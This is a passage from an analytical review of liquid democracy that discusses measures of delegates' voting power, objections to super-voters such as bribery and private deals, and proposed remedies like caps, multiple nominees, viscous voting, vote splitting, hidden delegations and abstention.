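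Such indices are hard to compute in large groups. Zhang and Grossi estimated theirs from 15,000 random subsets at a time. In *Measuring a Priori Voting Power*, Colley, Delemazure and Gilbert (2023) develop related indices for groups in which a social network limits who can delegate to whom. They prove that computing how often a voter is decisive is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to problems for which even finding one may be infeasible. Faster formulas exist for some networks, including those in which everyone is connected to everyone else.

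Grossi and colleagues avoid this difficulty by measuring the power of both delegators and gurus as expected weight, the quantity used earlier for Rosa's binary tree. A delegator's expected weight is the average number of votes that would reach them, whether they cast those votes or pass them on. In the chain, Cem's expected weight of 1.75 is almost as high as Dora's 1.875 because he can vote and keep most of the votes she would otherwise receive.

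Expected weight equals a measure from network science called Random Walk Decay centrality. To calculate it, one follows a vote along the delegations, stopping at each step with probability 1 − *p*, and counts each person the vote reaches once. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, counts every visit, so it exaggerates the power of people in delegation cycles. Hugo and Iris, who delegate to each other, each have an expected weight of 1.5 at *p* = 0.5, which is the number of votes Hugo would cast on average if he voted. PageRank gives each of them 2 because it counts the same votes again each time they go round the cycle. It would also give 2 to every member of a longer cycle.

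A platform could calculate expected weights quickly enough to display them during a decision. Nitsche (2026), in *New Research on Power in Liquid Democracy*, presents the measure as an alternative to counting delegated votes. Nitsche co-wrote the underlying paper and, as one of LiquidFeedback's developers, has a stake in the measure. Expected weights depend on *p*, which a platform would have to estimate from its own records. Grossi and colleagues note that *p* may also differ from person to person.

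A more serious limitation is that expected weight ignores the threshold for winning. In the original group of nine, Dora has three people behind her and Gita has two. At *p* = 0.9, their expected weights are 3.44 and 2.71, so Dora seems only about a quarter more powerful. But 59 percent of the time, all five of their delegators rely on their delegates, and Dora alone then decides the result if the votes in the cycle drop out. A platform could measure power rather than weight by drawing many random delegation graphs with the same *p* and counting how often each member's choice would change the result, though this would take longer to compute.

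## Objections to concentrated voting power

Many people object to super-voters for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Even if Dora always voted correctly, the other eight members of the group could complain that she decides everything. A platform that could measure each member's power exactly would still have to decide how much power one person should have.

### Unequal influence

On the egalitarian view, members should have an equal say over outcomes as well as an equal right to take part. Gita votes and speaks for two other people, but she cannot change a result that Dora decides alone.

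Defenders answer that everyone starts with one vote, and that Dora holds more only because other voters gave her theirs and have not taken them back. Blum and Zuber (2016), in another article titled *Liquid Democracy*, argue that the system is more egalitarian than purely representative democracy, because any citizen can vote on any issue, whereas elections leave policy votes to representatives. They also expect it to draw on more expertise, since people can choose a different delegate for each policy area. They still regard unequal voting power as a problem in the basic model. They propose treating delegates as trustees, who use their own judgement on behalf of the people they represent, and holding them to norms of deliberation.

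Voting power can be less concentrated under delegation than in a parliament, even when one person holds a great many votes. In a parliament where four disciplined parties hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the seats, the effective number of votes is 3.3. In an electorate of 10,000 where one super-voter holds 41 percent of the votes and many others hold small shares, it is between five and six. But Voorbergen (2024), in *Liquid Representation*, a thesis on the legitimacy of delegative voting, points out that parties have the expertise and resources to monitor their politicians, which delegators lack. The comparison with parliaments is also of little relevance to a club whose members used to vote on everything themselves.

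Consent is a weaker defence because, although Ann, Bob and Cem agreed to let Dora cast their votes, Gita never agreed to let one person outvote her. Defenders can reply that Gita would also have lost if the three had copied Dora's ballot. Voorbergen compares delegation to a show of hands in which Alice raises her hand when Bob does, and Bob raises his when Charles does. Nobody would forbid Alice from copying Bob. According to Gölz and colleagues, Behrens and colleagues argue that people can always coordinate like this outside the system, so restricting delegation would only make their influence harder to see.

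Voorbergen accepts this analogy only for groups small enough for everyone to follow the discussion and see how delegates vote. That restriction seems right, because someone who copies a ballot has to turn up for each decision, whereas a standing delegation also covers issues nobody had thought of when the member set it up. Delegation makes informal influence larger and longer-lasting as well as visible.

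*Readers Asked LiquidFeedback Developers Answer*, in The Liquid Democracy Journal, rejects systems without transitive delegation for violating the "equality of direct and delegating voters". If Ann delegated to Bob and he could not pass on her vote, she would lose it whenever he delegated his own.

### What happens when delegators can step in

Grossi and Nitsche argue that critics exaggerate the inequality by counting every vote a delegate might receive. When delegators can choose to vote themselves, a vote is less likely to reach a delegate the more delegations it must pass through. They conclude that direct delegations contribute more to lasting power than transitivity does. They also warn that restricting transitivity could backfire, because members would delegate directly to the people they expect to vote.

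This conclusion depends heavily on how often delegators vote. The technical appendix gives a limit of one extra expected vote per chain, but omits a condition that Grossi and colleagues add in their later paper, that people must vote directly at least half the time. If people vote directly only 1 percent of the time, a very long chain gives the person at its end an expected 100 votes. Grossi and Nitsche reply that 100 votes are less than 1 percent of the total in any system with more than 10,000 participants. Their reply addresses a single chain, but many chains can lead to the same person, as in Rosa's binary tree.

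A participation rate of 50 percent also seems optimistic. Even the delegates in the blockchain organisations that Hall and Miyazaki studied voted much less often than that, and the people who delegate to them are unlikely to be more attentive.

Grossi and Nitsche acknowledge that equal participation is a simplification and that important decisions attract more voters. This matters more than they suggest, because uneven participation can raise a delegate's average weight and concentrate it on the issues that get the least attention. Suppose 90 percent of Rosa's delegators vote directly on prominent issues and 10 percent on obscure ones, and the two kinds of issue are equally common, so average participation is still one half. Rosa's expected weight is about 1 on prominent issues and 445 on obscure ones, for an average of 223. If half voted directly on every issue, her expected weight would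 be 10.

Whether restrictions could backfire also depends on how often delegators vote directly. If they do so half the time, 18 direct delegations give Rosa as much expected weight as her whole tree, so a ban on re-delegating votes could easily backfire. If they do so only 10 percent of the time, she would need about 493 direct delegations, nearly half the membership, to match the tree's expected weight.

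### Bribery and pressure

If 10,000 people vote directly and split 5,200 to 4,800, a briber has to change 201 votes to reverse the result. The briber only has to bribe one person if a super-voter casts 4,100 of the 5,200 votes.

An outsider who wants to change the result may do best to target someone who delegates instead of voting. *Controlling Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (Alouf-Heffetz, Inamdar and colleagues, 2024) studies an outsider with a limited budget who changes where delegations go. In the group of nine, persuading Cem to delegate to Gita would move three votes and turn Dora's 4–3 victory into a 6–1 defeat. Finding the changes that use the least of the budget is easy in some of the cases studied, but in others no fast method exists under standard assumptions.

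Concentrated voting power can cost a briber more than dispersed power. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) examines quadratic voting, in which a holder's votes grow with the square root of their tokens. Suppose one person holds 100 tokens, 100 others hold one each, and each small holder would sell their vote for $1. If every token carries one vote, $100 buys half the votes. Under quadratic voting, the same $100 buys 100 of the 110 votes. Giving small holders more influence therefore helps a briber unless those holders also raise their price. A super-voter with a reputation to protect might demand far more than $100, though one payment would be much easier to hide than a hundred.

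Threats can be cheaper than bribes, and they work best against people whose identities are public. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* cites the 2016 US Electoral College, where some members received death threats and two resigned instead of voting. Arbitrum, a blockchain network, is a closer parallel to delegative voting because lobbying markets there openly sell delegated voting power for individual proposals.

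An attacker may be able to change the result just by keeping a super-voter from voting. In an example from the same paper, six of ten voters prefer one option, but it loses because five votes depend on a delegate who abstains. In the paper's simulations, up to 49 percent of votes are lost when popular delegates fail to vote. Super-voters can reduce this risk by naming a delegate of their own, which Grossi and Nitsche recommend in case a super-voter forgets to vote.

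Defenders rely mainly on recall and public votes to guard against bribery. If Dora votes suspiciously, her delegators can see it and withdraw their votes at once, whereas they might wait years to replace a member of parliament. But Gölz and colleagues note that she could do serious damage before anyone notices, and withdrawing a delegation does not undo a decision already made.

Public votes also let the briber check that Dora did as she promised. According to Voorbergen, LiquidFeedback's developers believe that electronic voting cannot be both anonymous and verifiable. They accept that open ballots may make their software unsuitable for government decisions. The essay *melting democracy* suggests a compromise in which only people with many delegated votes have to vote publicly. This would protect ordinary members, but bribers could still check on super-voters. *Resilient Liquid Democracy*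 proposes encrypting delegations until the count, so nobody can see during the vote who has become powerful. The delegations then become public, so a briber who pays afterwards could still check them.

### Deals between a few people

Gölz and colleagues worry that super-voters who jointly hold a majority might make private deals instead of trying to persuade the other members. Suppose that in a group of 100, Ines casts 30 votes and Jon casts 25, counting their own. Each wants a proposal that benefits their own supporters at the other members' expense. They could privately agree to vote for both proposals, which would then pass with 55 votes.

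| Members | Each gains from Ines's proposal | Each gains from Jon's proposal | Each gains from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with Ines | $10 | −$5 | $5 |
| 25 with Jon | −$6 | $12 | $6 |
| 45 others | −$6 | −$5 | −$11 |
| Whole group, in total | −$120 | −$75 | −$195 |

If everyone votes for their own side's interests, each proposal fails. If Ines and Jon agree to support both, both pass by 55 votes to 45. Recall does not protect the other 45, because only Ines's and Jon's supporters could withdraw their votes, and they benefit from the deal. The voting record would show that Ines and Jon voted together, but not what they promised each other.

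Party leaders make similar deals in parliaments, and 55 direct voters could make this one if they could organise it. Some deals are useful, since an organisation has a single budget and must weigh proposals against one another. Blum and Zuber therefore want an executive to moderate package deals across policy areas. Voorbergen objects that setting priorities is a political task, so giving an executive this role would shift power away from the voters.

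### Losing track of a vote

Someone who delegates to a friend may not know who eventually casts the vote. Voorbergen describes two people who delegate their votes on healthcare to the same woman, one because she is pro-choice and the other because she has medical experience. She passes both votes to a pro-choice activist with no medical experience, who suits only the first. Voorbergen calls this "transitive delegation drift". If each step had a 90 percent chance of preserving a voter's original reason for delegating, five steps would preserve it only 59 percent of the time.

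Behrens and colleagues expect people to feel responsible for the votes they receive and to pass them on with care. Gölz and colleagues add that a path of personal trust connects each delegator to the person who votes, and that anyone along the path can withdraw their delegation. But if Ann delegates to Bob, she controls only that first step. If Bob passes her vote to someone she doesn't know, she can take it back and give it to another person, who may then do the same.

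LiquidFeedback members can look up where their votes go, so the main obstacle to monitoring delegates is time. The Dutch parliament voted on 4,545 motions in 2019, almost ninety a week. Many people would delegate to avoid following so many votes.

Valsangiacomo (2021), in *Political Representation in Liquid Democracy*, argues that delegators can put their effort into choosing a good delegate instead of monitoring one. Following the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, she recommends representatives who already share the voter's aims and would pursue them even without the threat of losing votes. Delegative voting should make such people easier to find, because anyone can stand and specialise in a single subject. This is a good answer for direct delegations but less convincing for long chains, in which the voter chose only the first delegate.

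### Members who give up

In the Pirate Party, many users became inactive after the arguments about super-voters. Voorbergen mentions another likely cause, the board's frequent refusal to accept the platform's results. Members may have stopped voting because the results had little effect, regardless of who dominated the vote.

How much a super-voter reduces the value of an ordinary vote depends on how the others vote. Suppose 1,001 members have one vote each. If 1,000 of them vote by coin toss, the remaining member's vote decides the result in about one in 40 decisions. If a super-voter with 100 votes joins, this falls to about one in 6,000 decisions, because the coin tosses rarely produce a margin large enough to offset those 100 votes. But if every level of support is equally likely, as the Shapley index assumes, an ordinary vote decides about one result in 1,000 with or without the super-voter.

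Real voters do not behave like coin tosses, so other members' votes probably matter more alongside a super-voter than those members fear. The fear can still do harm by leading members to stop voting. If they leave their delegations in place, they add to the weight of super-voters, which gives the remaining direct voters more reason to stop. Defenders can fairly reply that some members may stop voting because they would rather leave a question to someone else, which is what delegation is for.

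### When no option is correct

The accuracy results assume that one option is correct for everyone. Gölz and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and the survey by Grossi and colleagues separates models that make it from models in which people have different preferences.

Suppose nine neighbours must decide whether to install a lift or lower their fees. The five upstairs want the lift, and the four on the ground floor want lower fees. Nora lives on the ground floor and knows more about buildings than anyone else. She always votes for lower fees, and everyone who does not delegate votes in their own interest.

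| Who delegates to Nora | Nora's weight | Votes for the lift | Votes for lower fees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 5 | 4 | Lift |
| Three ground-floor neighbours | 4 | 5 | 4 | Lift |
| One upstairs neighbour | 2 | 4 | 5 | Lower fees |
| Three upstairs neighbours | 4 | 2 | 7 | Lower fees |

With a weight of 2, Nora changes the result, but with a weight of 4 she does not if all her delegators live on the ground floor. It matters here whether she shares her delegators' interests. If she acted as a trustee for three upstairs neighbours, she might cast all four votes for the lift, which would win by 6 to 3. If she had delegators on both floors, no vote of hers could serve them all.

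Direct voting is no longer an obvious standard of comparison either. If the lift is worth $100 to each person upstairs but costs each person on the ground floor $300, a direct vote approves a project that leaves the group $700 worse off. Some people would still call that the right result because a majority wanted it.

One could try to save the accuracy model by defining competence as the chance of choosing what is best for the person whose vote it is, but a delegate's competence would then depend on whose vote she casts. Suppose Nora recognises her own interests 90 percent of the time and votes accordingly. Her competence is 0.9 when she votes on behalf of a ground-floor neighbour who shares her interests, but only 0.1 when she votes on behalf of someone upstairs whose interests are the opposite. The better she knows her own interests, the worse she represents the people upstairs, unless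 she is willing to vote against those interests.

Delegates may not share their delegators' interests. In the Pirate Party, delegators had agreed with their future delegates only somewhat more often than random pairs of users agreed with each other. Many decisions also involve both facts and interests. Nora may be the best person to estimate what the lift will cost, and the accuracy results are relevant to that estimate, but her expertise does not determine who should pay.

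## Rules that limit a voter's weight

Most remedies for super-voters aim to keep any one person's weight small, whether the worry is wrong decisions, bribery or unequal influence. Researchers have proposed capping weights, letting people name several delegates, reducing a vote's weight each time it is passed on, splitting votes, and hiding delegations until the count. A group can also do without delegation and let members who doubt their own judgement abstain.

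### Caps

No local delegation rule can have positive gain and also do no harm. In *Liquid Democracy*, Kahng and colleagues avoid this limit with GreedyCap, a rule that relies on a central coordinator. The coordinator must know which neighbours each voter approves, meaning those more competent than the voter by a fixed margin, but need not know anyone's exact competence.

The coordinator picks the person approved by the most voters and assigns those voters to that person as delegators, up to the cap. That person and the assigned delegators then leave the pool, and the coordinator repeats the procedure with everyone who remains, so no vote is delegated more than once.

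Suppose everyone in the group of nine knows everyone else and approves anyone more competent. Dora's competence is 0.8, Gita's is 0.7 and the other seven members' is 0.6. With a cap of three votes per person, Dora might receive Ann's and Bob's votes and Gita might receive Cem's and Eve's, while the other three vote directly. The group is then right 80.6 percent of the time, compared with 80.1 percent under direct voting. A cap of two raises this to 81.8 percent because more people still vote.

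Kahng and colleagues prove that GreedyCap has positive gain and does no harm under two conditions. The cap *C* must grow with the number of voters *n*, but more slowly than √log *n*. Every voter's competence must lie between β and 1 − β for some fixed β above zero, so no voter is almost always right or almost always wrong.

The proof is hardest for groups in which direct voting would give the correct option within about *n*/log *n* votes of half. Suppose *n*/*g* people delegate, where *g* may grow with *n*. If *g* grows more slowly than log *n*, these delegations raise the expected number of correct votes enough to carry the group past one half. If fewer people delegate, their delegations must add little to the variance of the result. They add at most about *C*²*n*/*g*, which is negligible next to the variance under direct voting only if *g* grows faster than *C*². The proof therefore requires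 *C*², the square of the cap, to grow more slowly than log *n*, so that some *g* meets both conditions.

Without the condition on competence, delegation can make the group less accurate even under a cap of two. Suppose a voter with a competence of 1/3 knows one person, whose competence is 2/3, and nobody else knows anybody. Of the others, *k* are always right and *k* − 1 are always wrong. Under direct voting, the group succeeds if either of the two uncertain voters is right, which happens 7/9 of the time. If the weaker one delegates to the stronger, the group succeeds only 2/3 of the time. The loss is 1/9 however large *k* is. Two factions whose members always follow the party line could come close to this case.

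The theorem limits the cap only as *n* grows without limit, so it does not set a cap for a group of any given size. With natural logarithms, √log *n* is only 2.6 for 1,000 voters, 3.0 for 10,000 and 3.7 for a million, but a cap of 50 in all three groups would still satisfy the theorem if the caps for far larger groups grew slowly enough. The theorem also guarantees nothing about any particular group, whether the cap is 3 or 50.

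An organisation must therefore choose its cap on other grounds, and a low cap prevents many people from delegating as they wish. If 10,000 members include ten experts to whom everyone else wants to delegate, a cap of three votes per expert, including the expert's own, lets only 20 people do so. The other 9,970 have to vote, abstain or find someone else. A cap of 100 would still exclude 9,000. Gölz and colleagues reject caps because many of these people could copy an expert's ballot.

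### Two nominees instead of one

Gölz and colleagues propose a voluntary alternative. A member who trusts several people can name all of them, and a central mechanism then chooses one for each delegator to keep the largest weight of any voter as small as possible.

The mechanism must first count as many votes as it can, or it could reduce the largest weight by discarding votes. In the original group of nine, Dora had four votes, Gita had three, and Hugo and Iris delegated to each other. If Hugo also names Gita, the mechanism sends his vote and Iris's to her. The largest weight rises from four to five, but all nine votes are counted.

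The largest weight grows much more slowly when members name two nominees instead of one. When members join one at a time and choose nominees at random from earlier members, the expected largest weight with one nominee grows at least as fast as *n*ᵖ, where *n* is the number of members and *p* is the chance that a member delegates. With two nominees, Gölz and colleagues prove that the largest weight is log₂ log *n* plus a constant, with probability approaching 1 as *n* grows. Going from 1,000 members to a million then adds about one vote to the largest weight. With one nominee and *p* = 0.9, the same increase in membership would multiply the first member's expected weight by about 500.

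The constant can still be large when most people delegate. At *p* = 0.9, about 1,000 gurus share 10,000 votes, so at least one of them must have ten or more.

The proof uses a simple method. As each delegator arrives, it traces their two nominations to the gurus at the end and gives the vote to the guru with less weight. A heavy guru gains a vote only if both nominations lead to gurus at least as heavy. This happens to about 1 percent of delegators if such gurus hold 10 percent of all votes, and to about 0.01 percent if they hold 1 percent. Computer scientists call this effect the power of two choices and use it to spread work evenly over machines.

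It is NP-hard to choose a delegate for every voter so that the largest weight is as small as possible. It is also NP-hard to guarantee a largest weight within a factor of ½ log₂ *m* of that minimum, where *m* is the number of gurus, even if nobody names more than two people. With 1,000 gurus, that factor is about 5. A known fast method guarantees a factor of 1 + ln *m*, which is about 8 for the same number of gurus.

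These worst cases did not matter much in simulations. In runs with 5,000 members, the simple method came close to the best possible result, and a standard optimisation program found the best result quickly even for groups as large as those on the biggest real platforms. Most of the benefit came from allowing a second nominee, and further nominees added little. Much of the benefit remained when only some delegators named two people. Choosing between the nominees by coin toss was no better than having one nominee.

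Letting delegators name two people instead of one stops helping when nearly everyone names the same person. In simulations with the popularity exponent γ at 1, two nominees still kept weights much lower than one did. At γ = 2, 99 percent of delegators named the same person twice, so the mechanism had no alternative to pick. That setting is extreme, but a party with one famous leader might resemble it.

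The method does not use information about competence, so it may move votes from a better judge to a worse one. The benefit of spreading votes more evenly often outweighs this loss. If no guru holds more than 50 of 10,000 votes, the effective number of votes is at least 200. Even if each guru is right only 60 percent of the time, the group would then be right about 99.8 percent of the time, provided the gurus err independently.

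Members might also suspect the coordinator of steering votes towards a preferred outcome. Gölz and colleagues therefore suggest two stages. People first name their delegates or register to vote, and the mechanism settles all delegations before anyone casts a ballot. Delegators who dislike the delegate chosen for them can still vote themselves.

### Votes that shrink as they travel

In viscous democracy, which Paolo Boldi and colleagues introduced in 2011, each step in a delegation chain multiplies a vote by a factor *f* between 0 and 1. A guru's weight is the sum of *f*ᵏ over all the votes that reach them, where *k* is the number of steps each vote has travelled. The guru's own vote has *k* = 0 and counts in full. When *f* = 1, this is ordinary delegation.

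In the chain from Ann through Bob and Cem to Dora, *f* = 0.8 gives Dora a weight of

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ = 2.95.

Gita, at the end of a chain of three, has a weight of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44, so Dora still wins. But if *f* is 0.6 and Eve and Finn both delegate directly to Gita, Gita's weight is 2.20 and Dora's is 2.18. Three people then outvote four because their votes pass through fewer delegations.

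This is the formula for expected weight with *f* in place of *p*, so the centre of a star again gets far more weight than the end of a long chain. Viscosity therefore limits people at the end of long chains much more than people who receive many direct delegations. It also gives members a reason to delegate directly to the final guru, which would undo much of the limit.

In *Optimizing Viscous Democracy*, Armstrong and colleagues show that the best factor depends on who stands at the end of the chains. In their example with three gurus, described earlier, the ordinary weights are 5, 2 and 2. Once *f* falls below about 0.85, the two lighter gurus can outvote the heaviest, and if they are right only 40 percent of the time, accuracy drops from 90 percent to 59 percent. (The paper gives 77 percent, which does not fit these competences.)

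In another example, an intermediate factor works best. Six gurus each have a competence of 0.8 and four direct delegators. Three other gurus only guess, and each is at the end of a chain of 30 people.

| Factor *f* | Weight of each better guru | Weight of each guesser | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.913 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.942 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 0.913 |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 9.6 | 0.745 |
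| 1 | 5 | 30 | 0.500 |

In this example, the better judges happen to have short chains. If the guessers had the direct delegators and the better judges had the long chains, a factor of 0.4 would favour the guessers.

Armstrong and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 voters on random networks. The best factor was often between 0 and 0.5 when average competence was above one half, but ordinary delegation was usually best when average competence was below one half. They reported possible improvements of up to 10 to 20 percent.

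Viscous voting improves on ordinary delegation here, but this does not show that it beats direct voting. The paper calls *f* = 0 a form of direct democracy, but at that setting everyone who delegates loses their vote and only the gurus' votes count. In the last example, nine people would decide for 120. To choose *f* well, an organisation would also need to know whether its members were right more often than not, which is usually in doubt.

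Armstrong and colleagues accept that viscosity departs from "one person, one vote" and may be unsuitable where equality matters. In a club, for example, it would be hard to justify counting Ann's vote half as much as Dora's because Ann delegated hers to Bob. Armstrong and colleagues recommend viscosity for group recommendations, joint investment and tasks such as predicting a share price.

### Splitting a vote

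If voters can only delegate whole votes, the resulting weights can only approximate the optimal log-odds weights. Zhang and Grossi let voters divide their votes. A coordinator calculates each voter's optimal weight and scales the weights so that they add up to the number of voters. Voters whose scaled weight is below one keep that fraction of their vote and give the rest to voters whose scaled weight is above one, in proportion to how far each recipient's weight exceeds one.

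In the group with two experts and three weaker voters, each weaker voter keeps 0.36 of a vote and gives 0.32 to each expert, which produces the optimal weights given earlier.

In the group of nine, Dora's scaled weight is 2.46, Gita's is 1.50 and everyone else's is 0.72. Accuracy rises to about 83.6 percent, from 82.5 percent when Ann and Bob give Dora their whole votes. Zhang and Grossi prove that coordinated splitting can reach the optimum in any network that connects all the members, even if people can delegate only to their neighbours.

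The method requires the coordinator to know everyone's competence, and most organisations do not have that information. In the earlier example of an overrated expert, the mistaken estimate lowered accuracy even with log-odds weights. The method suits a forecasting team with a long record of results much better than a political party.

Members could instead choose how to split their own votes among delegates, as the French Pirate Party's platform, Congressus, allows. Zhang and Grossi study voters who each try only to have their own vote cast by the most competent person. When these voters can split their votes, the resulting equilibria can be as inaccurate as those with whole votes but are never worse, and some are better. In simulations where voters usually but not always chose the better delegate, splitting sometimes made the group more accurate than direct voting.

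Gölz and colleagues also considered splitting each delegator's vote among the nominees but decided against it. In their simulations, splitting gave almost the same largest weight as choosing one nominee for each delegator. Splitting is easier to compute, but a delegator's vote may end up spread over many gurus, who are hard to hold accountable when each casts only a small fraction of it.

### Hidden delegations and fallback ballots

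*Resilient Liquid Democracy* describes a secure delegation network that encrypts delegations and also protects votes when a delegate is absent.

Each voter submits an encrypted form with a ranked list of delegates and an optional ballot of their own. A committee holds parts of the decryption keys, and a minimum number of its members must release their parts before anyone can read the forms. After the deadline, each vote goes to the voter's highest-ranked delegate who takes part. If none does, the voter's own ballot counts. If delegations form a cycle, a fixed rule moves one voter in the cycle to the next delegate on their list.

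Voters can replace their form until the deadline, and only the latest one counts. A voter bribed to delegate to Dora can submit that form, show the briber proof, and later replace it. The briber can see that a new form has arrived but not whether it differs from the old one. This protection fails if the briber insists on a single submission, unless the software resubmits everyone's form on a fixed schedule.

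The tests used data from a participatory budgeting vote on how to spend public money in the Swiss town of Aarau, 20 similar votes in other cities, and a survey of 60,000 US adults. Nobody had delegated in these, so the researchers simulated delegation. For Aarau, they used the 222 voters who had also completed a survey. The tenth with the most expertise served as delegates, and the half with the least expertise delegated their votes to them.

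The next table gives the share of votes lost in Aarau when 30 percent of the delegates fail to vote.

| What delegators submit | Random delegates fail | Most popular delegates fail |
|---|---|---|
| One delegate | 16.3% | 30.2% |
| A ranked list | 10.3% | 20.8% |
| A ranked list and their own ballot | 2.7% | 2.7% |

In the 20 other votes, losses from targeted failures fell from 26 percent to 3 percent. The 3 percent follows from the design and would be the same in any electorate. If delegates are a tenth of the voters and 30 percent of them stay away, 3 percent of voters cast no ballot. Everyone else's vote still counts because every delegator has supplied one.

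Some delegators probably would not supply a fallback ballot. People often delegate because they do not want to study the question, and a fallback ballot requires them to form an opinion on it. In the 20 other votes, about 10 percent of votes would be lost if only half of the delegators supplied one, and about 17 percent if none did.

The evidence that secrecy spreads votes more evenly is weaker. In the Aarau simulation, the largest delegate received 14 percent of first-choice delegations when delegations were hidden, and 64 percent when they were visible and popularity had a strong effect. But nobody has measured the strength of that effect for delegation, so the researchers chose it from a plausible range based on other online networks. Secrecy would also do little to limit the weight of people who were famous before the vote began.

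The paper measures accuracy by how closely a result agrees with the one full participation would have produced. When the less expert half of the Aarau sample abstained, agreement was 0.847. When they all delegated instead and the delegates voted on their own preferences, agreement fell slightly, to 0.825. It rose, to 0.908, only when delegates cast the average ballot of the people they represented. Delegates in the proposed system could not do that, because they do not learn who delegated to them until voting is over.

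When delegations are hidden, delegators also cannot see during the vote where a chain leads, so they cannot withdraw from a delegate who passes votes to someone they distrust.

### Abstaining instead

If the least competent members abstain, the average competence of the voters rises, and each still has only one vote. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, proves a jury theorem for people who learn from experience whether they should vote.

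In Karge's model, each person has a fixed competence but does not know it. They answer practice questions and learn after each one whether they were right. They use this record to calculate the probability that their competence is above one half, and they vote on the real question only if that probability exceeds a threshold. Someone who starts with no opinion about their own competence and gets three of five questions right would calculate a probability of about 66 percent. They would vote if the threshold were 50 percent and abstain if it were 75 percent.

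One of Karge's simulations has 50 people, half with a competence of 0.75 and half with 0.35, who answer 19 practice questions. With a threshold of 50 percent, a person votes only if they get at least ten right. About 99 percent of the better judges reach that threshold, but only 9 percent of the others do. The group is then right about 99 percent of the time, compared with about 73 percent if everyone votes.

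The guarantee that Karge proves is far more cautious. Let *qᵢ* be the probability that person *i* votes and *T* − 1 the number of practice questions. Group accuracy is at least

1 − e^(−*A*²/(2*B*)),

where *A* is the sum of (2*pᵢ* − 1)*qᵢ* over everyone and *B* is the sum of (*T* − 1)(2*pᵢ* − 1)² + 4. *A* is the expected lead of correct votes over wrong ones. For the 50 people, the formula guarantees an accuracy of only 17 percent. Because *B* grows with *T*, the guarantee eventually gets weaker with more practice, although practice helps people judge themselves. This is a weakness of the proof technique, which allows for the worst possible effect of every practice answer.

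Karge also proves that accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows, if average competence stays a fixed amount above one half and every competent person keeps some minimum chance of voting. Direct voting would also succeed in such groups. Abstention helps more when average competence is below one half, a case the theorem does not cover. If half of a large group has a competence of 0.65 and the other half 0.30, direct voting almost always fails. If the members first answered 19 practice questions, with the same threshold for voting, about 64 percent of the votes cast would be right, and the group would almost always succeed.

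A threshold that is too strict leaves too few voters. With a 99 percent threshold, a person needs 15 correct answers out of 19, and fewer than half of people with a competence of 0.75 would get that many.

Karge contrasts abstention with delegation, where a few people may collect most of the votes. People may also find abstention easier to use well, since participants in the experiments by Mooers and colleagues abstained about as often as theory recommends but delegated far too much. But abstention cannot give a very good judge more than one vote. In the group with two experts, accuracy reaches 91.8 percent if two of the three weaker voters abstain. This equals the accuracy of the best plan with whole votes but is lower than the accuracy with split votes. The three weaker voters would also have to agree on which one of them should vote.

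The method needs practice questions that resemble the real one and have known answers. Forecasters and medical panels may have these, but a political party deciding what to stand for does not. Karge is partly motivated by how AI language models tend to give confident wrong answers. The paper proposes testing the method on groups of these models in future work, but its own simulations do not use any.

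Abstention removes people's interests from the result along with their mistakes. In the Aarau data, the less expert half was younger than the rest, and four of the sixteen funded projects changed when this half was left out. A free clothes exchange and a boule project lost their funding, and 64 percent of their support had come from the people left out.

### Information, control and lost votes

| Rule | Information it needs | Central control | What happens to votes |
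|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyCap | Whom each voter approves | Coordinator assigns all delegations | All count in full, but many people cannot delegate |
| Several nominees | Whom each delegator trusts | Coordinator picks among the nominees | Some go to another trusted person |
| Viscous voting | Delegation graph, and average competence to set *f* | Organisation sets *f* | Delegated votes lose value at each step |
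| Optimal splitting | Everyone's competence | Coordinator sets every share | All count in full, in pieces |
| Hidden delegations | Ranked lists and fallback ballots | Committee opens the forms | Votes move on if a delegate is absent |
| Abstention | Each person's own past results | Organisation sets a threshold | Votes of uncertain people do not count |

Under GreedyCap, the coordinator, not the members, chooses the delegates. An earlier version of Zhang and Grossi's paper understates this role by describing GreedyCap as a local method with one centralized element, the cap, and their own method as fully centralized. A platform could impose a simple cap and let members choose their delegates, but the theorem does not cover that version.

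For an ordinary membership organisation, letting each member name several delegates seems the most practical of the six. Members only have to say whom they trust, which they know better than how competent anyone is, and every vote that can reach a guru still counts in full. The main weakness is that it cannot help when everyone trusts the same person.

An organisation might want to combine several nominees with hidden delegations, since both use a list of names from each delegator. It would then have to publish the exact procedure for choosing among nominees, including how it breaks ties, before voting began. Gölz and colleagues want the coordinator to settle the delegations before anyone votes, so that nobody can suspect it of favouring an outcome. The coordinator can't do this with hidden delegations, because the lists become readable at the same moment as the ballots.
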